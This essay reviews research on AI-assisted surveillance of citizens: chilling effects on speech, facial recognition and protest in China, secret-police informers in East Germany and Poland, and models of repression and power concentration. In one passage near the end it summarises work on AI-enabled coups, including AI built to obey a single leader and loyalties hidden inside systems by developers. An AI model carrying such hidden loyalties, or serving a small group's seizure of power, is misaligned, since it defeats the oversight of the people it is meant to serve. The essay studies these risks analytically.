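Lawyers have usually explained the chilling effect as deterrence. In this account, which *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* traces to the legal scholar Frederick Schauer in 1978, people avoid lawful speech because they can't be sure the authorities will treat it as lawful. They speak if the value of speaking is greater than the chance of punishment multiplied by the harm it would do them. Someone who values a post at $50 and would pay $50,000 to avoid deportation will delete it if they think the chance of deportation is greater than one in a thousand.

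*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) develops this idea into a formal model in which people choose how much dissent to express based on how well an authority can watch them, how much it tolerates and how harshly it punishes. Under perfect surveillance, bold people speak their minds and everyone else self-censors, regardless of how much they want to dissent. If the model is right, near-perfect AI monitoring would leave a country with a few open dissidents and hardly anyone voicing mild criticism.

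Penney (2022) thinks deterrence is only part of the explanation. He proposes that people who feel observed and are unsure how to behave look for the social norm and follow it. On this account, surveillance produces conformity as well as silence. People may say what they think others approve of, even if no one would have punished them for saying something else.

The two accounts lead to different expectations about AI monitoring:

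| If an AI system ... | Fear of punishment | Conformity |
|---|---|---|
| watches people but never leads to a penalty | people relax once they notice that nothing happens | people stay cautious while they feel observed |
| enforces a clear, narrow rule | other speech recovers, because people know it is safe | lawful but unusual speech remains rare |
| belongs to a company that can't punish anyone | little effect | some effect |
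| watches people who hold the majority view | no effect | they may speak up more |

Some of the evidence supports fear of punishment and some supports conformity. In Kazakhstan the reminder had its clearest effect on the question about protest, the most politically dangerous of the three, which suggests fear of punishment. Oz and Yanik's survey of 484 Turkish users of X also suggests this, since people who felt more watched were less willing to speak, but whether they thought they were in the majority made no difference. The Swiss participants faced no realistic penalty for an opinion on dating or television, and Penney's Wikipedia readers faced none for what they read. Conformity could explain these results, but so could fear of exposure, since people may dislike strangers knowing their business without caring what the norm is. Stoycheff's finding about people in the minority is the most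 direct support for conformity, but it is also the weakest statistically.

Where a state punishes speech, deterrence is probably the main cause, and better detection should increase the effect. Elsewhere, conformity and embarrassment matter more, and the effect should depend on how often people notice that they are being watched. A government or company that sent people frequent personal messages about their conduct would both deter them and remind them that they are being watched. Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier imagine such a system in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026). It detects littering or jaywalking and fines people on the spot. They compare it to an automated speed camera that can enforce any rule, and predict profound harm to democracy. This prediction goes well beyond the experiments, which found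 small effects, but no experiment has given people real, repeated penalties.

### What writers and activists report

Surveys produce much larger figures than experiments. After the 2013 leaks, the writers' organisation PEN America surveyed its American members, and one in six said they had avoided writing or speaking on some subject because of surveillance. The Intercept (2016) cited this as ample evidence that the fear is real and rational. The figure is a poor estimate for writers in general, because members chose whether to respond and those worried about surveillance had more reason to do so. PEN also campaigned on the issue and had joined the lawsuit against NSA surveillance that the Supreme Court dismissed in 2013. The survey is still useful as testimony from people whose work depends on free expression.

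The same problem affects surveys of the public. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to Penney's book on chilling effects, cites a survey taken after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was found to have harvested data from 87 million Facebook profiles. Of more than 2,200 American social media users, 42% said the scandal had changed how they behaved on Facebook, and 10% said they had deleted or deactivated their accounts. In a Swiss survey of 1,202 people, between 20% and 45% reported holding back, depending on the activity.

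Surveys tend to overstate self-censorship because people don't report their own behaviour reliably, especially when a question suggests that a sensible person would have been careful. Experiments measure the effect of one more reminder on people who already live with data collection, so they miss any caution those people had acquired before the study began and probably understate the effect. Some of the 33 Swiss participants who later joined focus groups said they were less guarded in the experiment than in daily life because they trusted the university. The total effect of surveillance on ordinary speech probably lies between the few percentage points found in the experiments and the 20% to 45% found in the surveys.

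Interviews can reveal what people gave up and how. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) studied Uganda and Zimbabwe in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* and report common themes that go beyond individual stories. A companion study, *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and Murray, 2023), draws on the accounts of people targeted by state surveillance in Zimbabwe, where officials combined social media monitoring with informers and physical surveillance. The surveillance damaged people's trust in one another and made it harder for human rights groups to organise, an effect that a survey question about someone's own posts would miss.

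Two of the same researchers, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, then worked with Gina Romero, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, on a study for which they collected testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 countries. They published it in April 2026 as *Pushed Into the Shadows*, according to Lawyers' Rights Watch Canada. Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* reports that some people responded to surveillance by moving to encrypted channels, softening their language or working less visibly, while others avoided particular meetings and colleagues. In Chile and Brazil, people in communities targeted by police drones stayed indoors when they heard one, and cases of anxiety and depression rose.

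Everyone who testified had been a target of digital surveillance, so the study can show how surveillance harms activists but not how common the harm is. The testimony alone does not support the study's conclusion that surveillance is a systemic threat to democracy. The study is also likely to miss the most severe effects, because activists who left politics for good are hard to find and have little reason to talk to the UN. Romero (2026) writes in *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* that she began hearing alarming accounts from protesters and organisations as soon as she took office in 2024. These accounts came from people who were still active enough to contact her.

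In research by The Citizen Lab (2026), a group at the University of Toronto, human rights defenders living abroad said they constantly felt monitored by the governments they had fled. Often, presuming that their data was being collected was enough to chill them, whether or not a threat followed.

Murray's university, Queen Mary University of London, has since described how AI might spread such caution beyond activists. It says that people are likely to change their daily activities if they know that AI systems which help decide on jobs, housing, finances and parole rely on extensive data. This prediction is based on research with people targeted by a government. Tenants worried about a landlord's software have much less to fear than dissidents do, but they are far more numerous.

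### Non-citizens in the United States

Foreign students and academics in the United States are among the first people in a democracy to have AI monitor their opinions under threat of a severe penalty. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. The same month, federal agents detained a permanent resident who had helped lead protests at Columbia University. In June the State Department told student visa applicants to make their social media accounts public.

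The American Association of University Professors and a group of Middle East scholars sued officials for targeting non-citizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian views. In September 2025 the federal judge William Young ruled that this violated the First Amendment, and found that the officials had meant to chill such speech and had succeeded. Academics who were not citizens said they had avoided protests, writing and foreign travel. They testified under oath about things they had actually given up, and the government could cross-examine them. But lawyers chose the witnesses to prove harm, so their testimony can't show how widespread the harm was.

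Three unions filed a separate lawsuit in October 2025 over the online monitoring itself, and surveyed their members for it. Among respondents who knew about the programme, over 60% from the United Auto Workers, which represents many university researchers, and over 30% from the Communications Workers of America said they had changed their social media activity. Among non-citizens, the shares were over 80% and over 40%. Unions preparing a lawsuit have an interest in high figures, and a change of activity could mean anything from tightening a privacy setting to no longer discussing politics online. Still, fear of punishment would produce the gap found in both unions between citizens and non-citizens, because only non-citizens can lose their right to stay.

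It is unclear how much of the fear came from AI. An immigration official testified in Young's court that most of the names his analysts reviewed came from Canary Mission, a private website that profiles critics of Israel. The arrests of a few well-known students may have frightened people more than the software did, but the software made it plausible that the government would find an obscure student's posts as easily as a protest leader's. AI monitoring can thus lead people who see how severely others are punished to believe they might be punished too.

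### Who is chilled most

Studies disagree about which groups react most strongly, partly because they measure different things. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, found that younger people and women were more likely to be chilled and less likely to take steps to defend themselves. In the Swiss experiment, women, older people and the less educated were less comfortable from the start, but the surveillance articles affected every group about equally. So women may say less online for reasons that predate the monitoring, including harassment by other users. Penney found that laws against cyberbullying might make women more willing to share things online. Monitoring that reliably stopped abuse could therefore lead some people to say more online and others less.

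In Kazakhstan, the reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among those who did not. People who know which opinions are dangerous have more reason to hide them. But the followers of foreign media were also much more willing to answer in general, and Karpa points out that the others may already have been too cautious for a reminder to make much difference. An experiment can therefore miss the most silenced people, because someone who never answers political questions can't refuse more of them.

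People can also censor themselves because of what happens to someone else. Penney found that some users held back after people in their social networks received legal threats. In 2020, New York police used facial recognition in an investigation of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist, and dozens of officers besieged him in his flat. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, but Ingram told interviewers that he had toned down his campaigning and withdrawn from social events. If his friends became more cautious too, identifying him affected many people.

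A few people react to surveillance by speaking more. Some Swiss participants became more comfortable after reading about surveillance, which Festic and colleagues attribute to a wish to regain a threatened freedom. In an American survey from 2003, people who held minority opinions and believed the government was monitoring them took part in more online politics than others did. This may be because active people were more likely to suspect surveillance, or because some people responded to it with defiance. An average effect near zero can result from some people speaking more while others speak less.

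### Do people get used to it?

If people adapt to being watched, the chilling effect of permanent AI monitoring should shrink over time. An opposing theory is that each reminder of being watched makes people more cautious for a while, and that caution builds up when reminders are too frequent for people to recover fully in between.

The six-week Swiss experiment offers some support for both. A preliminary analysis, *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance* (Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues, 2024), found that participants felt increasingly watched as the weeks passed, but became more comfortable voicing opinions and slightly less comfortable disclosing personal information. The final analysis found that comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points over the whole study, more than a surveillance article reduced it. However, participants were also getting used to the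 study, and its topics changed from one prompt to the next, so this rise doesn't show that the chilling effect itself faded. That would require the gap between responses to the surveillance articles and the control articles to shrink.

Six weeks is also short compared with a lifetime under monitoring. People can grow comfortable because they have learned that nobody reads their posts, or because they stopped raising difficult subjects years ago. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to record what people say as well as how they feel about saying it, starting before a monitoring system is switched on.

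## Surveillance and protest under authoritarian rule

Protest is harder to study than self-censorship because the governments most afraid of it control much of the record. Several studies have compared places with more and less surveillance, with conflicting results. In China, unrest spread less easily where police had bought facial recognition. In communist Poland, towns with more secret police officers had more strikes.

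### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines two datasets. One lists 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, which the GDELT project extracted automatically from news reports. The other contains almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The researchers picked out the contracts that police and other security agencies signed with China's facial recognition firms. In one of these, a city police department in the north-east ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

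They first tested whether unrest leads police to buy the software by comparing prefectures, the level of government below the provinces, over time. Purchases rose mainly in the quarter after unrest and only slightly before it, which suggests that police were reacting to events. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents in a quarter, was followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

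This makes the effect on unrest difficult to measure, because places with more software will tend to have more protest even if the software works. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to address this problem. When there is unrest somewhere in China, thunder, rain or wind can affect whether it also breaks out in a particular prefecture that day. The researchers used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. They then tested whether weather favourable to unrest produced less of it in prefectures that already had more of the software.

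The table shows how much unrest rises, in standard deviations, when the weather becomes more favourable to it by one standard deviation.

| What the prefecture has more of | Rise in unrest, average prefecture | Rise in unrest, prefecture with one standard deviation more | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.92 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Police facial recognition together with cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 | 62% |
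| AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals | 0.94 | 0.89 | 5% (not significant) |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1% (not significant) |

Cameras without the AI software did not reduce unrest. The last two rows test other explanations. If prefectures with AI were calmer only because they were better run, AI in schools and hospitals should also have been associated with less unrest. If police had simply cracked down after earlier trouble, past unrest should have weakened the effect of the weather.

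### What else could explain the Chinese result

The 25% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The design also relies only partly on chance. Weather alone did not predict unrest well, so the researchers had to combine it with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, which isn't random. Where the software was used wasn't random either, because police chose where to buy it.

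Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe tighter censorship and stricter control of civil society from late 2012 to 2020. Police acquired more facial recognition over the same years, so a general fall in people's readiness to protest could be mistaken for an effect of the software. The check on other public bodies makes this less likely, because their AI purchases also grew steadily and showed no similar effect.

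Prefectures that bought facial recognition may also have strengthened their police in other ways. When Beraja and colleagues controlled for police hiring, the estimate barely changed. They did not measure informers, online monitoring or neighbourhood patrols, so some of the estimated effect may come from those instead of the software.

Recorded unrest could also have fallen because police who buy facial recognition get better at keeping protests out of the news, which would leave fewer incidents in GDELT. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not suppressed reports of local unrest, and that their counts are close to those from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for a leader to go, or threats, such as a threatened boycott. The researchers found similar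 effects on all three, although censors would presumably care most about protests. These checks make censorship an unlikely explanation for the whole effect, but they do not directly test whether reporting changed after a purchase.

Facial recognition probably helped Chinese police contain unrest, though how much is still uncertain. Police purchases also helped the firms that sold the technology. Within two years of winning a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, a rise of nearly half. Many were for commercial customers, and the firms became more likely to export.

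### Cameras, software and neighbourhood workers

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer paper scheduled for a conference in August 2026, found a similar pattern in a much larger set of protests. Researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The density of cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests.

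Cameras did affect where people protested. In the most heavily monitored spots, protest fell within 200 metres of the cameras and may have risen between 200 and 400 metres away. Protesters, like thieves in Ecuador, can apparently avoid cameras by moving a few streets, but this does not help organisers whom the police can already identify. The researchers argue that facial recognition lets the authorities stop organisers before a protest grows. But their evidence is a correlation between cities, and cities that buy the software may differ in other ways.

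Other research, described in Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes*, does link cameras as well as human agents to fewer protests in China. But only the agents made it less likely that a complaint would escalate into unrest. They know the neighbourhood, reassure people and promise them attention, and they lose points in their own assessments if they fail to settle complaints. Some of the apparent effect of surveillance may therefore come from officials dealing with grievances, which a camera cannot do.

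These agents can also neglect their work, and Chinese cities now monitor them too. Many are "grid workers", each responsible for the households in a small area. They must carry phones that track their movements, and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. The Brown sociologist Han Zhang studied 51,611 government contracts and found fewer protests in cities that monitored their grid workers this way (Population Studies and Training Center, *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, 2026). Monitoring has little effect on average performance in ordinary jobs, but patrols are unusually easy to verify by location. Zhang adds that monitoring staff is cheaper for rulers than monitoring the whole population, and that the public accepts it more readily.

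If surveillance depends this much on people, other governments cannot get the same results just by buying Chinese equipment. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that importing the equipment would substantially improve another regime's surveillance, but that China's system is strong because of the Communist Party's organisation as well as the technology.

### Arrests before anyone gathers

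Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied what Chinese officials did with the better information they got from the Golden Shield, a national police project that began long before modern facial recognition. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, where people take complaints that local officials have ignored, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. A later phase added street cameras.

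Counties got the system at different times, so Xu could use difference-in-differences. Security spending rose 4% to 12% more in counties that had completed the first phase than in the others. For arrests, he used a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners, which contained 4,531 usable detentions from 2006 to 2017. The average county had 0.13 political arrests a year, and counties that piloted the street cameras had about 0.1 more, almost double the average.

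Across the 660 pilot counties, that comes to only about 60 extra arrests a year. Even so few arrests could prevent many protests if the people arrested were organisers. Without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, the estimate ranges from 0.04 to 0.11 depending on the method. By 2017 the gap between pilot and other counties had closed. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the system.

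He also tested whether better surveillance makes rulers less generous. He reasons that a government has less need to keep the whole population fairly content if it can tell its committed opponents from everyone else. Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the completed system, leaving a gap of about 31 million yuan per county, while security spending was about 29 million yuan higher. Counties with the camera pilots had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, but no fewer school pupils or welfare centres.

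Xu also counts a drop of about 5% in grain production as a sign of reduced public investment. This is weaker evidence, since a county losing farmland to suburbs would grow less grain regardless of policing. The spending results have a similar weakness, because police in the 40 or so prefectures that won an award for finishing the first phase early may have been better placed to obtain money anyway. However, spending had followed similar trends in these prefectures and the others before 2006.

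Xu did not measure protest, so the increase in political arrests could mean that police were preventing protests or that there were more protesters to arrest. His results fit the facial recognition studies because the surveillance system he studied gave police names and travel plans before people gathered to protest.

### Informers in East Germany and Poland

Before digital surveillance, a state needed informers to learn what people said in private. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had around 180,000 of them in a country of about 16 million. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied how this affected the places where informers were most common. The Stasi's regional offices recruited at different rates, so the researchers could compare neighbouring counties on either side of a regional border.

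After Germany reunified in 1990, people in East German counties that had been spied on more heavily trusted each other and public institutions less, and the difference persisted. They also had lower incomes and higher unemployment, and were less likely to be self-employed. Protests depend on people trusting one another, so heavy spying could make dissent harder long after it ends. But spying did not keep the East German government in power, which fell after mass protests in 1989.

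Poland's secret police also used informers. Hager and Krakowski (2022), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, compared the number of secret police officers in 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region in the south, with 276 strikes and protests between 1980 and 1986. These were linked to Solidarity, the independent trade union that later helped end communist rule. Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest, or 0.16 when comparing the same municipality over time.

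Unlike protest, sabotage was lower where there were more secret police officers. Hager and Krakowski measured sabotage by how little people achieved during unpaid Saturday work, which was officially voluntary but in practice compulsory. Each additional officer was associated with 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage. Hager and Krakowski attribute this to the discipline of the protest movement, whose leaders did not want to give the government an excuse to use force. However, the sabotage figures come from 1975 to 1979 and are too few to follow individual municipalities over time, so the result may reflect other differences between places with and without secret police.

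Interviews and memoirs suggest two reasons why spying might lead to protest. People were angry at the intrusion, and of the emotion words in dissidents' testimonies, the one for "angry" was most closely linked to surveillance. Because anyone could be an informer, people also had a reason to prove their loyalty to the opposition in public. When Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society that was home to an opposition group, its members suspected him of working for the police. They trusted him only after he took part in a public hunger strike.

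Police may send officers to places where they expect trouble, so Hager and Krakowski estimated the effect of surveillance using the secret police's recruitment of Catholic priests around 1950. These priests recruited further informers. The Church decided where each priest served, so chance partly determined which towns had a priest whom the police could pressure. This method at first gave an even larger effect on protest, of 0.15 to 0.18.

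In a correction published under the same title, Hager and Krakowski (2024) acknowledged that they had left their control variables out of one stage of the calculation that produced the larger effect. With the controls included, the effect on protest fell to 0.04 and was no longer significant, while the reduction in sabotage remained. The corrected interval for protest runs from about −0.06 to 0.14, which includes both zero and the 0.09 from the simpler comparison, so it remains unclear whether surveillance caused protest in Poland.

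### Why the results differ

Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl (2024), in *Preventing Dissent*, compared 111 non-democratic countries from 1962 to 2010 and found the opposite of the Polish study. Countries had less protest in years when they had a secret police force. The difference was larger than the fall in protest in South Africa after its first multiparty elections in 1994. Rulers don't create such forces at random, and the estimate became less precise when the researchers looked only at changes within a single regime, but the result held in most of their checks.

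Both findings could be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Choulis and colleagues compared having a secret police force with having none. Hager and Krakowski compared towns with more and fewer officers in Poland, which had a secret police force throughout. A force could make protest rarer across a country while extra officers provoked it in particular towns.

How visible the surveillance is may also matter. Hager and Krakowski think that it provokes protest only when it is fairly open, covers much of people's lives and seems never to end. They speculate that digital surveillance causes less anger because people notice it less, can escape it by staying offline and do not have to suspect their neighbours of informing. An experiment with more than 500 Chinese students, reported in Xu's *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (2020), offers some support. Digital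 and in-person surveillance both discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance was less likely to reduce trust in other people and in the government. However, the students may have hidden their distrust of the government, and people cannot avoid facial recognition in the street by staying offline.

The timing of repression is probably more important than its visibility. Xu cites Christopher Sullivan's research on Guatemalan police records, as do Choulis and colleagues. Police could destroy opposition groups by acting against the hidden work of organising, such as meetings and recruitment, but dissent escalated when they attacked open protests. Choulis and colleagues also cite a study of East Germany in which political imprisonment led to more protest. A system that identifies organisers early allows a government to act quietly against a few people and avoid the public violence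 that draws more people into protest.

Surveillance works less well against protest when there are no organisers to find. China is one of the most closely monitored countries in the world, yet in November 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, some holding blank sheets of paper. Police then used phone data and cameras to trace participants, and the protests soon stopped, though the government also dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Iran's cameras could identify women without headscarves, but each woman could defy the rule by herself, so the police could not end the defiance by arresting a few leaders.

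Surveillance may therefore plausibly provoke anger, but there is only weak evidence that the effect of this anger outweighs the effects of fear and early arrests. That evidence comes mainly from one region of Poland, where about a quarter of the population belonged to a union that could turn anger into strikes. Few opponents of a modern police state have a similar organization.

### Recognising protesters in Russia and Hungary

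Russian police have used facial recognition to punish protesters and to stop them. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found images of him online and arrested him in the metro a week later. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police had probably used facial recognition to find him, and ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

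A 2023 Reuters investigation of more than 2,000 Russian court cases found that facial recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Most had joined demonstrations in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, police also began to detain known activists in the metro before they could protest. In March 2024 the rights group OVD-Info reported that police were using camera footage to identify and detain people who had attended the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

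Large protests have become rare in Russia since 2022, but these cases cannot show how much facial recognition contributed. It probably made punishment more certain, but over the same period courts also made punishment much more severe by giving people long prison sentences for criticising the war, and many of the government's opponents left the country.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Budapest Pride and to use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendees could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The march went ahead in June with the support of the city's mayor, and organisers estimated that 100,000 to 200,000 people took part, far more than in any previous year. Police later announced that they would not penalise attendees.

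The ban gave people who had never been to Pride a reason to go, and a large crowd made each person safer. A modest fine was also much less frightening than a Russian prison sentence. Software could in principle have sent a fine to everyone it recognised, as speed cameras do, so a shortage of officers was probably not the main obstacle to fining people. Fining more than 100,000 people less than a year before an election would have been politically damaging.

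### What may carry over to democracies

Facial recognition can identify people in a crowd under any form of government, and moving a protest a few streets away from the cameras would be as easy in Manchester as in China. The evidence on early arrests applies less to democracies, because police there cannot lawfully detain someone merely for planning a peaceful march. Organisers usually announce such marches in advance, so police gain little by identifying them.

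Courts can also limit how police use cameras. In 2018 police in Cardiff used live facial recognition near a protest at an arms fair and scanned a campaigner named Ed Bridges. He sued, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the use unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. British police have since written more detailed policies.

Ordinary protesters in a democracy have less reason to fear prison than to fear that an employer, a relative or an immigration official might learn they were there. No study in China or Poland measured the fear of being identified in this way. Its effect on turnout could be small for a large lawful march and much greater for people with more to lose. Deportation, which foreign students in the United States feared, is closer to the penalties that authoritarian governments use.

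## Monitoring and the concentration of power

Researchers can compare Chinese prefectures that bought facial recognition with those that did not, but they have no similar way to test whether AI monitoring would let a small group stay in power when the people it rules want it gone. No government has yet relied on software to that extent. The argument that monitoring would have this effect is mostly theoretical, although there are data on some of its steps.

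### Why fewer watchers could mean less consent

A government that wants to find its opponents needs people to look for them. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and 180,000 informers, or roughly one person for every 60 East Germans. People who do this work can slow down, leak information or change sides. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence as AI replaces them, describes two ways that depending on people restrains governments. A government can't do too much harm to the groups from which it recruits its police and soldiers, because they could overthrow it or let others do so. Officers and whole units can also refuse particular orders.

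Software can take over much of the work of surveillance. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a language model could learn from a few examples to identify political dissent in amounts of data that once took millions of analysts to sift. If a government needs fewer people to watch the rest, it can rule with the consent of a smaller group, and fewer people are in a position to stop it.

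Suppose each employee of a secret programme has an independent one in 1,000 chance of leaking it. With 10,000 employees a leak is almost certain, but with 100 the chance is about 10%. Real employees influence one another, so the actual chances would differ, but the programme with fewer staff would still be easier to keep secret.

The political scientist Steven Feldstein made an early version of this argument, writing that AI helps autocrats with "principal-agent loyalty problems", the risk that the people who carry out orders have aims of their own. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought took it further in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025. They argue that sufficiently capable AI could replace many of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always required. They worry about AI systems built to obey one leader, loyalties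 that developers hide inside a system, and a few people getting much stronger AI than everybody else. Monitoring matters less in their account than AI that can do the work of soldiers, hackers and officials.

### Watching is only part of the work

The staffing argument is stronger for watching than for enforcing. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats still rely on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. London's facial recognition vans also depend on officers for enforcement.

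The evidence from China is mixed. Police there hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, as the argument predicts, but the state still relies on very large numbers of neighbourhood workers. Nathan Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that it is unclear whether AI has made public security much cheaper. He cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on public security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. However, one year's total can't show what the same control would have cost without AI.

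A railway booking system can automatically block people on a blacklist from buying tickets, so no clerk has to agree to turn them away and no police officer has to stop them at the station. If a government extended this to bank accounts, phone contracts and school places, a small staff could put heavy pressure on individuals. The government would still need people with weapons if a large crowd refused to go home, so the strong version of the argument depends on AI replacing force as well as surveillance.

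*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further than Lian and predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It argues that a ruler can't jail or frighten an AI agent, so "machine loyalty" is no loyalty at all, and that automation leaves more citizens out of work and angry. The loyalty argument is strong if a ruler hands decisions to autonomous agents, but much weaker for a face-matching program, which has no aims of its own and does what its operators set it to do. The ruler then depends on the operators' loyalty, and can pay and watch a few hundred engineers far more easily than a quarter of a million informers.

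### A model of repression before protest

Technology also helps the opposition. Phones and social networks make protests easier to organise, and after the Arab Spring many writers thought this would weaken dictators. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which technology helps both the government and the opposition.

In the model, a government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, such as monitoring people and arresting them before they can gather. An opposition group chooses how much effort to put into organising. Neither knows the other's choice when making its own. The government falls only if prevention fails and the opposition's campaign then succeeds:

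chance of downfall = (1 − chance that prevention works) × chance that the campaign succeeds

The government and the opposition both want to win, and for each side, every increase in effort is harder than the last. Better technology makes extra effort easier for both. The government represses more when it expects more organising, but the opposition organises less when it expects more repression, because its work is more likely to fail.

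Better technology therefore always leads to more preventive repression and a better chance of stopping the opposition early, while opposition effort can rise or fall. The table applies the formulas from Dragu and Lupu's worked example, in which each side's cost is its effort squared, divided by twice the level of technology.

| Level of technology | Prevention works | Campaign succeeds if prevention fails | Government falls |
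|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 24% | 1% |

Better technology at first makes the government more likely to fall, but beyond a level of about 0.58 it makes the government safer. The opposition tries equally hard in the first and last rows, but in the last row it almost never gets a campaign going. Campaigns that do get going succeed at the same rate in both rows, so a study of only those campaigns would miss the change.

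Dragu and Lupu also worked out what happens if a technology helps only one side. If it helps only the government, the government's chance of downfall declines steadily. If it helps only the opposition, repression still rises, because the government expects more trouble. The chance of downfall in their example again rises and then falls. Governments that can adopt the first kind of technology and block the second should therefore last longer. Facial recognition belongs mainly to the first kind, since protesters have little use for it.

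Under this model, fewer massacres of protesters could mean either that governments respect human rights more or that they now prevent protests so effectively that none take place.

The model's units are arbitrary, so nobody can say whether a real country is at 0.25 or 4. The model also treats the government as a single actor whose staff always obey, and it leaves out the anger that repression can cause, though the evidence from Poland that anger can outweigh fear is weak. Its prediction that better surveillance leads to more early arrests fits Xu's findings on the Golden Shield, but the same prediction follows from a simpler theory.

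### When neighbours do the enforcing

A government with too few enforcers could get citizens to punish one another. In *Digital Dystopia* (2021), the economist Jean Tirole modelled how a social score might do this. He calls the paper an exercise in "(social) science fiction" and does not argue that scoring has produced such a society anywhere.

Each person in the model chooses whether to treat other people well and whether to comply with the government. Other people care only about the first choice, because they want to know whom they can trust, but the government knows both. If it publishes the two separately, everyone ignores the political one, and people who dislike the government have no reason to pretend otherwise. But it can instead publish a single score that is good only for people who both treat others well and comply. Strangers then use the score to judge whether someone is trustworthy,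 so dissenters look untrustworthy even if they treat others well.

Suppose everyone loses 1 unit of well-being by behaving well and gains 0.5 from a good reputation. People also get satisfaction from behaving well, spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the half of the population whose satisfaction is above 0.5 will do it. Complying with the government takes away 0.2, so with separate ratings nobody complies. With a combined score, people must do both to earn a good reputation, losing 1.2 in all, and only those whose satisfaction is above 0.7 will do so. Compliance rises from zero to 30%, and good behaviour falls from 50% to 30%. In Tirole's model, only a sufficiently autocratic government accepts this trade-off.

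The scheme works best among strangers, because friends, relatives and villagers already know who is reliable and ignore the score. Tirole then supposes that the government also marks down anyone who associates with dissenters. People with good scores start to avoid dissenters, and others comply for fear of being shunned, even though they will never have a good score. This works better where few people were inclined to dissent to begin with, because where many already do, a bad score is weaker evidence of dishonesty and avoiding dissenters means giving up more friends. Facial recognition and phone data make it easy to find out who associates with whom, which the Stasi had to learn from informers.

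The scheme has two requirements that real governments may find hard to meet. The government needs a near-monopoly on ratings, because a private firm would do better business with a score that left politics out. It also has to stick to a published formula. If officials mark down critics whenever they like, people can no longer tell from the score who is trustworthy, so they stop consulting it.

China's social credit system mostly doesn't fit the model, because its main blacklists record specific failings, though Rongcheng's points scheme came closer. Tirole's mechanism does not require a dictatorship. He notes that Booking.com's default ranking of hotels has taken into account whether a hotel pays its commission on time, which matters far more to the company than to guests. A majority in a democracy could similarly use a combined score against a minority's way of life.

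### What frightened people hide

Both models assume the government has good information, but a government that people fear may not. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that party officials had gathered in Bucharest and was visibly shocked when it jeered him; he was dead within days. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, and the less he knows about the danger he is in.

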